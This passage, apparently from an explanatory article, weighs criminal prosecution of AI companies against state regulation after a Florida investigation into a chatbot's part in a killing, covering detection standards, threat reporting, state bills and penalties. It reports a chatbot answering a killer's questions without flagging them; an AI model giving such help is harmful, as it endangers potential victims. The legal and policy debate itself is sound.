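I find that reply only partly convincing, because a chatbot can process a message without detecting the plan in it. If the test is what the chatbot detected, a company whose chatbot is worse at detecting plans would be safer from prosecution. A test based on what a person would have recognised is close to negligence, with the chatbot held to the standard of a reasonable employee.

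Defendants could also raise a Section 230 defence against any of these laws, and President Trump's task force on state AI laws might challenge them in court.

### Regulation and the case for criminal penalties

Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, thinks prosecutions cannot replace the regulation that Congress and the Trump administration have failed to provide. He told AFP that regulation would be "a much more sensible system". A murder trial concerns one company's part in one crime after people have died, while a regulator can tell every company beforehand what to test and when a person must review a conversation. The regulator can also change the rules as the software changes.

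Uthmeier's own complaint supports Garrett's view. Perry reports that Uthmeier said Ikner's questions should at least have been flagged to the police, so that officers could make their "own criminal threat assessment". The legislature could require companies to report credible threats that their staff find, much as many states require therapists to act on a patient's threats. Requiring companies to search every conversation for the police would be riskier, because courts might treat the searches as the state's own and require warrants. ChatGPT also has so many users that even a low rate of false alarms would send many innocent people's conversations to the police.

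Governor DeSantis proposed an "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights", although many in his party wanted federal law to override state rules, according to MultiState's *Florida's "AI Bill of Rights" Tackles Chatbots and Privacy*. The Florida Senate's *CS for SB 482* (2026) would have let a state department enforce privacy rules for AI companies through consumer protection law and civil penalties. Senator Brodeur introduced a later version for a special session. The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) on that version is dated 24 April, three days after Uthmeier announced his criminal investigation. Neither version seems to have become law.

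Other proposals deal more directly with dangerous answers. An Ohio bill on chatbots that suggest self-harm would let the state's attorney general seek up to $50,000 per violation and order companies to stop, according to Government Technology's *Ohio Lawmakers Seek Penalties When Chatbots Promote Self-Harm* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* describes a model bill, endorsed by more than 70 advocacy groups, that would treat chatbots as products and let attorneys general write safety rules. Under a similar law in Florida, Uthmeier could set a safety standard in advance instead of asking a jury to derive one from murder law.

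Sheppard doubts that regulation is enough for software that can help so capably with killing. She thinks criminal liability would give the government "sharper teeth". A company of OpenAI's size might treat a $50,000 penalty as a business expense, but it could not dismiss a court-appointed monitor or a suspension so easily. Prosecutors can also act when victims cannot afford to sue. In the spring, AFP reported that no US civil case against an AI platform had yet produced a judgment against the company.

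Sheppard worries that prosecutions might slow American developers and help less ethical rivals abroad. Suspending ChatGPT in Florida would also punish law-abiding users there, so a judge might be reluctant to order it.

Legislators could combine the two approaches by setting specific safety duties and making it a crime to break them knowingly or to lie about compliance. Prosecutors would then look for evidence such as a false record of a safety test, similar to SabreTech's signed work cards, and would not have to work out what a chatbot "knew". The charge against OpenAI would be breaking a safety law, which is much narrower than taking part in a murder.
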